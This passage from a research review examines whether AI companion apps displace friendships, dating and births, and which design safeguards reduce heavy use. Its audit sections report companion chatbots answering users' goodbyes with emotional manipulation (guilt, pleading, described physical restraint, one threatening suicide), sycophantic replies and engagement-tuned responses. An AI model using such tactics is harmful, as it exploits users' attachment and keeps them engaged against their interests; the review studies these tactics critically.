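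With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable trait, so a few months of chatting are unlikely to shift it, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. That is plausible, but the link between chatbot use and later isolation may also be a chance result, because Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and the link appeared with only one of the two measures. The evidence for compensation is stronger because it appears with both.

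Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or the birth of a child. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but that neither breakups nor other major events predicted more chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the idea that a sudden loss both drives people to chatbots and makes them lonelier. A slower change, such as worsening depression, could still do both.

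Even if chatbots make people feel more isolated, that doesn't show that they see less of anyone. A person can have dinner with the same friends every Friday and come to feel less understood by them. Folk and Dunn's result has a reasonable order of events but concerns a feeling, so it belongs to a different argument from Zhang and colleagues' result, which concerns hours spent with people but can't show which came first.

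Some uses of a chatbot may also increase contact with other people. In an experiment that Dunn describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for an unrelated task.

Long-term trends can't show whether chatbots reduce conversation either, because people were already talking less before these products existed. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist who analyzed recordings from 22 studies, estimates that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or about 28% in total. If that decline has continued since ChatGPT's release in 2022, only a faster decline could be evidence that chatbots contribute to it.

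### Marriage, children and work

Evidence on marriage and children mostly concerns what people want or how they feel about a current partner. A survey of 503 Chinese users of virtual partners found some links to a stronger wish to marry and others to a weaker one. Grace and colleagues studied fertility intentions in 2026. Intentions are weak evidence of actual marriages and births. For example, Perry found that single men who used pornography wanted marriage more, but this does not show that pornography leads to marriage.

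Among the young American couples in *Secret Soulmates*, people with a romantic chatbot reported lower-quality relationships with their partners, according to Deseret News. Most of them kept at least part of their chatbot use secret from their partner. The chatbot may have damaged the relationship, or people in disappointing relationships may have turned to chatbots. As with pornography, the secrecy itself could do harm even if the chatbot takes up very little time.

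Folk and Dunn's list of life events, which included starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent, comes closest to a record of actual partnering and births. They used these events to control for outside pressures on people's social lives, not to check whether chatbot users were less likely to experience them. Neither their panel nor Zhang and colleagues' was designed to test whether companions keep people from finding a partner, having a child or holding a job.

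In the first survey of the Character.AI panel, 59% of participants were in a romantic relationship, compared with 48% of those who completed the second. Single people were more likely to return, so the difference is not evidence that a year of using Character.AI broke up couples.

A proper test would need many more people than the Character.AI panel, which ended with about 228 single people, all of whom had used a companion. Suppose that 20% of single people who don't use an AI companion start a relationship within a year, and that using one lowers this to 16%. Researchers would need about 1,450 single users and as many single non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

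## How far the older findings carry over to AI companions

No study has directly tested whether AI companions keep people from finding partners, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from games, social media and pornography. This is reasonable only where companions share the features that produced the earlier effects.

### Four products compared

The table describes a typical product of each kind.

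| | Video games | Social media | Online pornography | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main need it meets | Achievement and play, sometimes company | Contact, news and status | Sexual arousal | Affection and a listener, sometimes sex |
| Needs other people? | Only multiplayer games do | Yes | Only as performers | No |
| Adapts to the user? | A little, through difficulty and matched opponents | Yes, in what it shows | Yes, in what it recommends | Yes, in every reply |
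| Usual cost | Free or a one-off price, plus extras | Free | Mostly free | Free to start, then a subscription and extras |
| What earns its maker money | Sales and in-game purchases | Advertising | Advertising and subscriptions | Subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising |

AI companions stand out because they don't depend on other people and they adapt closely to the user. A companion works just as well for someone who knows nobody, whereas Instagram is nearly useless to someone whose friends have left it. A companion also writes each reply for one person and can draw on what that person said weeks earlier, while social media and pornography sites mostly select from existing material. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned long before.

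The business model of AI companions is closest to that of games. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as they stood in November 2025. All five used in-app currencies, and three gave users some currency for opening the app each day.

Advertising and subscriptions give companies different incentives. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer sessions bring in more money. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however many messages they send, while the company pays for the computing power each message uses. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore profits from keeping users for years, but not necessarily from longer sessions.

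### Time, function, friends and standards

Games took up young men's spare time partly because people tire of them slowly, but AI companions seem to hold people's interest better for an evening than for a year. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, report that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the extra appeal of a friendly chatbot also faded within a month.

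Time spent with AI companions may mainly replace other screen time, as much of the time spent on games and Facebook did. But young adults now have less time with friends to lose. Morell and Lawrence cite a fall from 12.8 hours a week in 2010 to 5.1 in 2024. Losing an hour a week would now cut that time by about 20%, compared with 8% in 2010.

A bigger worry is that AI companions could replace what people get from relationships. Pornography offers arousal without company, whereas a companion offers conversation, affection and, on some apps, sex. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The Replika survey covered only current users, so it missed people who had lost interest. A companion can't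 share the rent, hold someone's hand or have a child, so it could replace a confidant more easily than a spouse.

The way whole peer groups moved online carries over less well to AI companions. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of teenage social life, a phone becomes more useful as more friends use one. A companion's usefulness doesn't depend on how many friends use one, so that part of its value is roughly zero. If the other numbers in their illustration stay the same, a group that has moved to phones keeps using them at prices up to 3.5, compared with 1.5 for companions.

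A group could still tip into staying home, because each person who stays in with a companion leaves fewer people for the others to meet. But the shift would be easier to reverse. Large spillovers through friends, which the higher iPhone estimates depend on, are also less likely. This makes trials on individuals more informative for companions than for social media, since someone who gives up a companion doesn't lose touch with friends who keep theirs.

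The last mechanism is a change in what people expect from each other. Morell and Lawrence cite a 1980s experiment by Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant, who showed some people pornography over six weeks and others ordinary films and television. Those who saw pornography were more likely to be dissatisfied with their sexual partners and twice as likely to think marriage might become obsolete. The men also wanted children less. The experiment measured attitudes, and nobody knows whether these people went on to marry less.

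Companions can raise a different kind of expectation, because they are patient and usually agree with the user. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* could count on hers to take her side against her boyfriend. Sycophantic chatbots lowered people's satisfaction with real conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, which is some experimental evidence that this mechanism carries over. The effect probably depends on the companion's design, though. Another participant's companion insulted her and objected to her dress, so it is unlikely to have raised her expectations of human boyfriends.

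### Tuning replies for longer conversations

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, describes how it optimized its chatbots for engagement. It trained a second model on records of user interactions to score possible replies by how engaging they were likely to be, then discarded low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

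*Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares chat models by retention and by average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that high-quality, engaging conversations are likely to keep people longer. That may often be true, but people also stay longer when a chatbot makes it awkward to leave.

### Replies to goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, though the researchers call the farewells real. It exchanged four messages with the companion before sending a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now".

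On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies described the character restraining the user, for instance by grabbing their arm.

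In three other collections of chatbot conversations, the researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4 to 9% of conversations on those apps include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

The audit is weaker evidence about companies' intentions. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, though its maker had openly tuned replies for engagement. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may refuse to let the user go because the role calls for it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes an extreme case in which a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book.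 Flourish's result does show that a company can offer a companion without such replies.

To measure how a companion's reply to a goodbye affects people, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. The software then told participants to say goodbye, sent one of six replies and let them stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

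| Reply to goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

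(The neutral reply was slightly different in the second experiment.)

The increase of up to 14 times reported in the abstract applies only to the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times the average in the neutral condition, an increase of 82 seconds. Someone who fell for the same trick every day would lose just under ten minutes a week, or about 3% of the 5.5 hours that Sahandi and Banks's companion users averaged. Tricks that delay people as they leave can't displace much on their own. Features that bring people back the next day could matter far more, but the experiment didn't measure return visits.

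People stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted that it had more to say, and some wrote more out of anger when it pleaded or tried to restrain them. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. About three quarters of those who sent another message after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. Longer use is therefore a poor sign that a conversation was good, although *Blending Is All You Need* treats it as a good one.

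Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid tactics that make users want to quit. Pleading and restraint put people off the app, while hinting that the companion had more to say kept them longest without making them more inclined to leave. A company that tested replies for long-term retention would probably drop the first two tactics and keep the hints.

### Levels, daily rewards and a bankruptcy

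In a 2026 audit of whole apps rather than farewells, Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that serve the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Many come from games. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Linky also has leaderboards and slot-machine games. When the researchers said they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision.

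The audit shows that companion apps use techniques designed for engagement, but not how well they work. Its count is a poor measure of harm because it includes small subscription buttons and unclear prices, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing ended. They also used new accounts for a short time.

Keeping users engaged doesn't guarantee a profit either. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company spent heavily on running its product, earned little from it, and told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company still named a "safe and engaging experience" as a top priority.

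Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that, during the bankruptcy, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app, its AI models and users' chats. A company that can sell what people confide has a reason to get them to confide more, even if they pay nothing. Falling computing costs would strengthen that reason by making long conversations with free users less expensive.

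### Reasons to expect a stronger effect

Julian De Freitas, who also worked on the study of goodbyes, gives the most developed theory in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He starts from attachment theory, which holds that people look to particular others for comfort and safety. People with such a bond try to stay close, suffer when separated, turn to the other when upset, and feel secure enough to explore the world. He finds some evidence of all four signs among companion users. Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher.

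The theory predicts unusually strong bonds because AI companions combine features that other things people get attached to have only in part. They respond, seem to understand, approve of what the user feels, don't judge and are always available. Human partners sometimes judge and aren't always available. But this list includes only things companions do well, and adding touch, mutual friends and a shared home would favour people. A strong bond with a companion also needn't weaken other bonds. People who grieve for a dog were attached to it, but that doesn't mean they avoided dating.

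De Freitas proposes a second mechanism. A companion that seems hurt may trigger the urge to look after it, so leaving means abandoning something that seems to need help as well as losing a source of comfort. Users might then give the AI care they would otherwise have given to people. His own experiment offers little support for this so far. Of the five tactics for keeping people from leaving, pleading delayed them the least, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed.

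That result doesn't rule out the theory, because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes and the theory predicts a stronger effect among attached users. Researchers could test this prediction by building up attachment in one group before the companion pleads. The paper also acknowledges that the best studies on whether companions replace human contact lack a comparison group without AI.

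Another argument is that AI companions could lead young men who have bad luck early in dating to give up on it. For example, a shy 19-year-old gets turned down a few times, tries an AI girlfriend and stops looking. Two years later he tries again, but real women seem slow to reply and hard to please, and he has had no practice. Companions have improved by then, so he goes back to one. Births would fall if enough young men in each generation followed this path, even if most users did not.

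This story depends on three assumptions, none of which researchers have tested directly. The first is that he would have kept looking for a partner without the AI, though some men in his position would have given up anyway and spent the two years on games. The second is that the break does lasting harm rather than just delaying his first relationship. The third is that companions improve faster than people tire of them. Better voice and video could make that happen, but strengthening a trait doesn't always make a companion more attractive. Kirk and colleagues' participants preferred a moderately friendly chatbot to the friendliest one.

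Morell and Lawrence treat AI companions as the next step after pornography, adding emotional satisfaction to sexual satisfaction. They conclude that companions are already replacing real relationships, based partly on a misreading of a Common Sense Media survey. They write that more than half of teenagers use AI companions daily, but according to De Freitas's summary of the same survey, 13% used them daily and 52% used them at least a few times a month.

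Morell and Lawrence also cite a finding that heavy pornography users are the most open to romance with an AI. They suggest that satisfying physical desires online prepares people to seek emotional satisfaction there too. But men may turn to both pornography and AI companions because they lack partners. If so, the companions might take time from pornography rather than from relationships.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

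In Folk and Dunn's panel, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots, so some companion users were already lonely before they started. We should therefore infer a smaller effect from surveys. A real effect could still do harm, because single and lonely people are also the ones who still have a partner to find. A single man who talks to Replika every night may miss the chance to meet someone, whereas a married man can do the same and stay married.

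Companions might also help people practise social interactions, and 18% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had used them for this. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one. This is evidence that companions can complement human relationships, but it comes from a wellness product. A companion that always agrees may help a nervous teenager start a conversation without teaching him how to get through an argument. Nobody has tested whether practising either skill with a companion leads to more dates.

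Earlier alarms about media are another reason for doubt. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every wave of new technology sets off a rush to protect children, and warns against a moral panic over chatbots.

Half of American homes had a television by 1955, but American fertility kept rising until 1957. This timing weakens Morell and Lawrence's suggestion that television may have contributed to the steep fall in fertility around 1960. Some other warnings about new media were partly right. Games probably reduced young men's working hours a little, and quitting Facebook made people slightly happier. Past exaggerated warnings are a good reason to demand evidence, but they are a poor guide to the effects of AI companions, which are the first of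 these products that can hold a conversation by themselves.

The small average effects in trials are harder to dismiss. For example, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD among people who gave up AI assistants. If companions work similarly, the typical user has little to fear. But an average of 0.10 SD could mean that everyone's loneliness fell by that much, or that it fell by a full standard deviation for one person in ten and didn't change for the rest.

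### Heavy users behind a small average

Research on gaming gives some idea of how many people might develop serious problems with AI companions. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as a pattern in which people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder*, pooled 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people have it, or about 2% when they used only the studies with better samples. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues (2017) estimated between 0.3% and 1%. The estimates vary so much partly because researchers use different questionnaires and cut-offs.

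There is no agreed diagnosis for companion use, so these percentages can't be applied to it directly. They do show how a trial could miss serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a companion makes 3% of its users lonelier by 1 SD, which is a lot, and has no effect on the others. The average effect would be 0.03 SD, and a trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trials that capped the payment for stopping may also have missed many heavy users.

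### From heavy users to a national decline

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 10% of young adults use AI companions heavily, and heavy use makes them 20% less likely to find a partner. If they would otherwise have found partners at the same rate as everyone else, the number of young adults who find partners falls by 10% × 20%, or 2%. The table shows the result for other values of both percentages.

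| Share of young adults who are heavy users | Their partnering falls by 5% | Their partnering falls by 20% | Their partnering falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |

Both inputs are unknown. In surveys, 2.4% of American adults online had used AI for romantic chat within six months, and 13% of teenagers used companions daily. These figures give some idea of the share of heavy users, but they don't measure hours of use, and someone who uses a companion every day may spend only five minutes on it. The fall in partnering is a complete guess, and partnering would rise if companions mostly gave people useful practice.

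If heavy users would have found partners only half as often as other people even without AI, this selection effect would reduce the total from 2% to about 1.1%.

The total fall also depends on what happens to the people heavy users would have met. Suppose Tom, a heavy user, never meets Anna, whom he would otherwise have married. If Anna stays single, two people are single because of Tom's companion, and the total fall could approach 4%. If she marries someone who would otherwise have stayed single, the number of couples doesn't change. The original 2% amounts to assuming that about half the people in Anna's position marry someone who would otherwise have stayed single.

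In 2024, 32% of Americans aged 18 to 29 lived with a partner. A 2% fall would lower that share to about 31.4%, and a 12.5% fall, the largest in the table, would lower it to 28%. The larger fall would be about half the proportional fall since 2014, most of which happened before AI companions were common. The effect on births could be smaller still, because some of the people affected would find a partner a few years later and have the same number of children.

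## Design safeguards tested on users

If a small group of heavy users suffers most of the harm, a safeguard has to work on people who find the product hard to put down. In the Facebook and ChatGPT trials, people quit the product altogether, but companies usually prefer changes that let people keep using it, such as a daily limit or a reminder to take a break. Researchers have tested these changes mostly on social media.

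### A bonus and a limit

Economists often describe addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and poor self-control, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured the two separately in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

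To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, its use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. Without a habit, use should have returned to normal at once.

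To test for self-control problems, another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. They weren't paid to set limits, and anyone who already used their phone as much as they wanted would have had no reason to. Yet 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

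The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. Use actually fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limits when they reached them. Ordinary limits may achieve even less, because the experiment's surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. People also rarely use the limits already built into phones and platforms, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment.

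The bonus and the limits also differed in where the time went. The table gives changes in minutes per day.

| | Bonus, while it was paid | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| The six apps on the phone | −56 | −22 |
| Other apps on the phone | No detectable change | +12 |
| The six apps on other devices (participants' estimates) | −8 | +4 |

The limits cut time on the six apps, but about half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. When other devices are counted too, the limits freed only about six minutes a day, while the bonus freed about an hour. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. One possibility is that a limit on Instagram still lets people do other things on their phones, whereas the bonus gives them a reason to plan a different evening. None of the main survey outcomes measured time with other people, so people may not have spent the extra hour with friends.

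The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly because people concentrated better and felt less distracted. The effect of the limits was 0.04 SD and not statistically significant.

### How a habit doubles the effect

Allcott and colleagues estimated that poor self-control accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, about twice what the limits removed. The extra comes from habit, because use in one period raises use in the next. A cut of 56 minutes lowered use by 19 minutes in the following three weeks, so each minute of use adds about 0.34 minutes to the next three-week period (19 ÷ 56). They also estimated that about 30% of a habit survives from one period to the next, so the same minute adds 0.10 minutes to the second period, 0.03 to the third, and about 0.49 in total across all later periods.

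In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Suppose that this is how much poor self-control adds directly, and that it goes on adding it indefinitely. The resulting habit then adds 0.49 minutes for every minute of the total:

total = 24.3 + 0.49 × total

total = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all the effects of poor self-control, but people often postponed the limits, so the true figure could be higher. The calculation also assumes that habits fade at a steady rate for much longer than the experiment lasted.

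Individuals differed widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A strict limit for everyone would inconvenience many people who would gain little from it.

### Pauses and pop-ups

People install the app One Sec to interrupt their own habits. When they open Instagram, for example, One Sec makes them wait briefly and then offers to close Instagram. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment in which 280 people opened their chosen apps 57% less after six weeks. They backed out of 36% of their attempts to open them, and also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week.

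These people had chosen to install One Sec, and the fall in attempts was measured against their own first week, so some of them might have cut down anyway. A follow-up online experiment with 500 people tested the app's features separately. Giving people the option to back out reduced the number of video clips they watched the most. The wait also reduced it, but a message asking people to think about what they were doing did not.

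*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of interrupting people who had been scrolling through short videos for 15 minutes. Over seven days, 104 people experienced a pop-up suggesting a break, a vibration that grew stronger, and a pattern of dots that gradually covered the video. Half the time, people stopped within 7 seconds of the pop-up, compared with 28 seconds for the vibration and 56 for the dots. The pop-up worked best for people with little self-control.

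The median break before the next recorded session was 3.4 hours, but the software recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes. Someone who came back after two minutes and scrolled for ten would still appear to be taking a break. The study also had no group without an interruption, so it can rank the three methods but can't show how much scrolling any of them prevented.

People also tire of tools they can switch off. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* examined 472 people who still checked in daily with a self-control app. More than half (252) received no reminders from it because they had turned them off or set the threshold too high to trigger one. A systematic review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* found that locking people out worked better than notifying them, but that rigid locks often frustrated users.

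A waiting period before people can extend a limit is a possible compromise. The idea is that people are less tempted by an extension that starts in five minutes than by one that starts immediately. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people to wait zero, two, five or twenty minutes for an extension, or to have no option to extend. The 2026 brief leaves the comparison of waiting times to a later paper.

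Spending less time on social media may not be enough to change how people feel about using it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomized trial of Wellspent, an app that showed people a full-screen message when they reached their own limits. Wellspent cut the time they spent on their most problematic social media apps, but it didn't significantly reduce their scores for problematic social media use or make them more confident that they could control it.

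### Reminders chosen by the company

TikTok introduced a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's tests, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). Kentucky's attorney general had summarized internal documents about the prompt in a lawsuit against TikTok, and reporters could read the material because it was improperly redacted.

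That is a fall of 1.4%. Teenagers averaged well over an hour, so many of them must have seen the prompt, and evidently most carried on. Unlike the people in the limits experiment, they hadn't chosen the limit themselves. In a preliminary finding in February 2026, the European Commission similarly criticised TikTok's time management tools as easy to dismiss.

According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint also alleges that TikTok judged the prompt partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. TikTok told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and relies on outdated documents. Still, a company that earns money from users' attention has little reason to make a reminder work well.

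A reminder can even increase use. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, it boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

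Luo and colleagues suggest that some people liked the celebrity videos used as reminders, so the recommendation system showed them more celebrity content, which kept them watching. This is plausible, but the effect seems large given how few people received a reminder. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the boost stopped after a person's first reminder. If the extra 16% of users who received a reminder accounted for half of all late-night viewing, their own late-night viewing would have had to rise by about 30% to produce the average increase.

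### Feeds by date and by stated preference

Unlike limits and reminders, a feed ordered by date changes the product itself. It removes one of the main attractions, the ranking of posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election in which people moved to date-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram.

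*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that had a different result. Researchers randomly assigned active users to a date-ordered or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, but switching to the date-ordered feed had no comparable effect. Perhaps people who had used the algorithmic feed had already found and followed accounts they liked, and kept seeing them after the switch. A safeguard may therefore work better if it is introduced before people form such ties.

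Another approach is to ask people what they want to see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Twitter users each rated about twenty tweets as wanted, unwanted or neither, and the researchers built a feed from each person's ten highest-rated tweets. When they broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to political opponents, the feed contained less angry and partisan content than Twitter's own. This comparison covered only the content of a short sample feed, so it doesn't show whether people would spend less time on a platform that ranked posts this way.

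Changing what a feed shows can have little effect on how long people use it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank posts for 9,386 people over six months, mainly to reduce political hostility. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The study found no effect on well-being. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes on phones might have had larger effects.

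### Break reminders and disclosure in chatbots

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, and Character.AI introduced a notification after an hour of use. The closest tests of such reminders, from older media, suggest that a message people can dismiss with one tap will do little. An hour is also a high threshold. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, although the social users surveyed by Sahandi and Banks averaged about 47 minutes. A reminder after an hour would therefore reach mainly heavy users, and although they are the right people to reach, they may be the least likely to take a break when reminded.

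Pauses before opening an app should be easier to apply to AI companions, because they run on the phone and don't depend on the app's content. Researchers could use One Sec's method on Replika without its developer's help. They would need to check whether people who decided not to open Replika then had the same conversation with ChatGPT.

The sleep campaign also suggests that if a companion itself tells a user to get some rest, the user may take the message as a sign of affection and stay to answer it. A plain notice from the app, outside the character's voice, seems less likely to have that effect. A trial could randomly assign users to one message or the other and record how long they stay.

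Disclosure means telling users that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI, for example, has shown notices that its characters aren't real people. This is essential for someone deceived by a chatbot posing as a human, but people who download an AI companion already know what it is, and some become attached anyway.

The direct evidence on disclosure covers only first impressions. The children in Kim and colleagues' study felt less close to a chatbot that pointed out that AI has no feelings than to a caring one, but the two chatbots also differed in other ways, and the children only read transcripts. The study therefore can't show whether disclosure alone would change how long children talk to a companion or how much time they spend with friends.

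### Less affection and more human contact

There is stronger direct evidence on making chatbots do less to encourage a relationship. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who used the colder versions were less sad when conversations ended, but no less lonely. Reducing warmth may therefore make a companion easier to leave without improving people's social lives.

Reducing flattery looks more promising. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, a neutral chatbot left people more satisfied with their real-life interactions than a sycophantic one, though it didn't measurably increase the time they spent with others. Companies could also remove the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. Most users would save only seconds per conversation, but the replies don't benefit them.

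A companion could also encourage people to see each other. Elizabeth Dunn's experiment on preparing for difficult conversations is direct evidence that a chatbot can increase human contact, but its participants already had someone to talk to and a reason to do so. A general suggestion to call a friend may be as easy to ignore as TikTok's prompt, and it could hurt someone who has none.

More specific help might work better. A university's chatbot could offer to introduce lonely students to each other. Li and colleagues introduced pairs before they started texting, and their trial supports the introduction itself, but researchers would still have to find out how many students accept one from a chatbot.

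### Closing open-ended chat to minors

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, which goes much further than a reminder. In the closest experimental evidence, Zhao and colleagues found a small fall in loneliness among adults who accepted payment to give up assistants they used mostly for work.

Teenagers who lose one chatbot can also switch to another, as adults in the limits experiment switched to other apps. Teenagers who miss a particular kind of conversation have even more reason to look for a substitute. If many moved to general-purpose assistants, the ban could greatly reduce use of Character.AI but barely change how much teenagers confide in chatbots.

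The age limit creates a natural experiment. Users who had just turned 18 kept open-ended chat, while those a few months younger lost it, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers could compare how their loneliness and time with friends changed over the following months. The comparison would be less reliable if many younger users gave a false age or borrowed an adult's account. It would also provide little evidence about 13-year-olds, who may depend on companions differently from those close to 18.

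### Sudden changes to a companion

In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, blocked erotic role-play with its companions, which began changing the subject or turning users down. Many users described the change on Reddit as a rejection or a bereavement, and moderators of the main Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The next month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

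Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some said they had lost a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

Forum posts show that removing a feature can seriously hurt some users, even if the feature was bad for them. The grief in them also fits De Freitas's finding that Replika users expected to mourn strongly if they lost their companion. The posts can't show how common such distress was, because people who barely noticed a change had no reason to post.

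Unlike people who give up a product in a trial, these users hadn't agreed to stop and didn't know when or whether the old companion would return. Many still had an app that used the same name but no longer behaved like the companion they knew. Their distress is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people chose to leave a companion or had several months to prepare.

Withdrawing a companion gradually might do less harm than removing it suddenly. In the bonus experiment, about two thirds of the reduction in use disappeared within three weeks of the last payment, so a short break may not be enough to end a habit. A company planning to retire a companion could warn all its users early and slowly reduce daily time for a randomly chosen group. It could then compare the two groups' distress, and whether they turned to friends or to another chatbot. Bringing the companion back for subscribers,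 as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, relieves their distress but also lets a company charge people to keep a companion they love.

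## Legal limits on games, pornography, social media and AI companions

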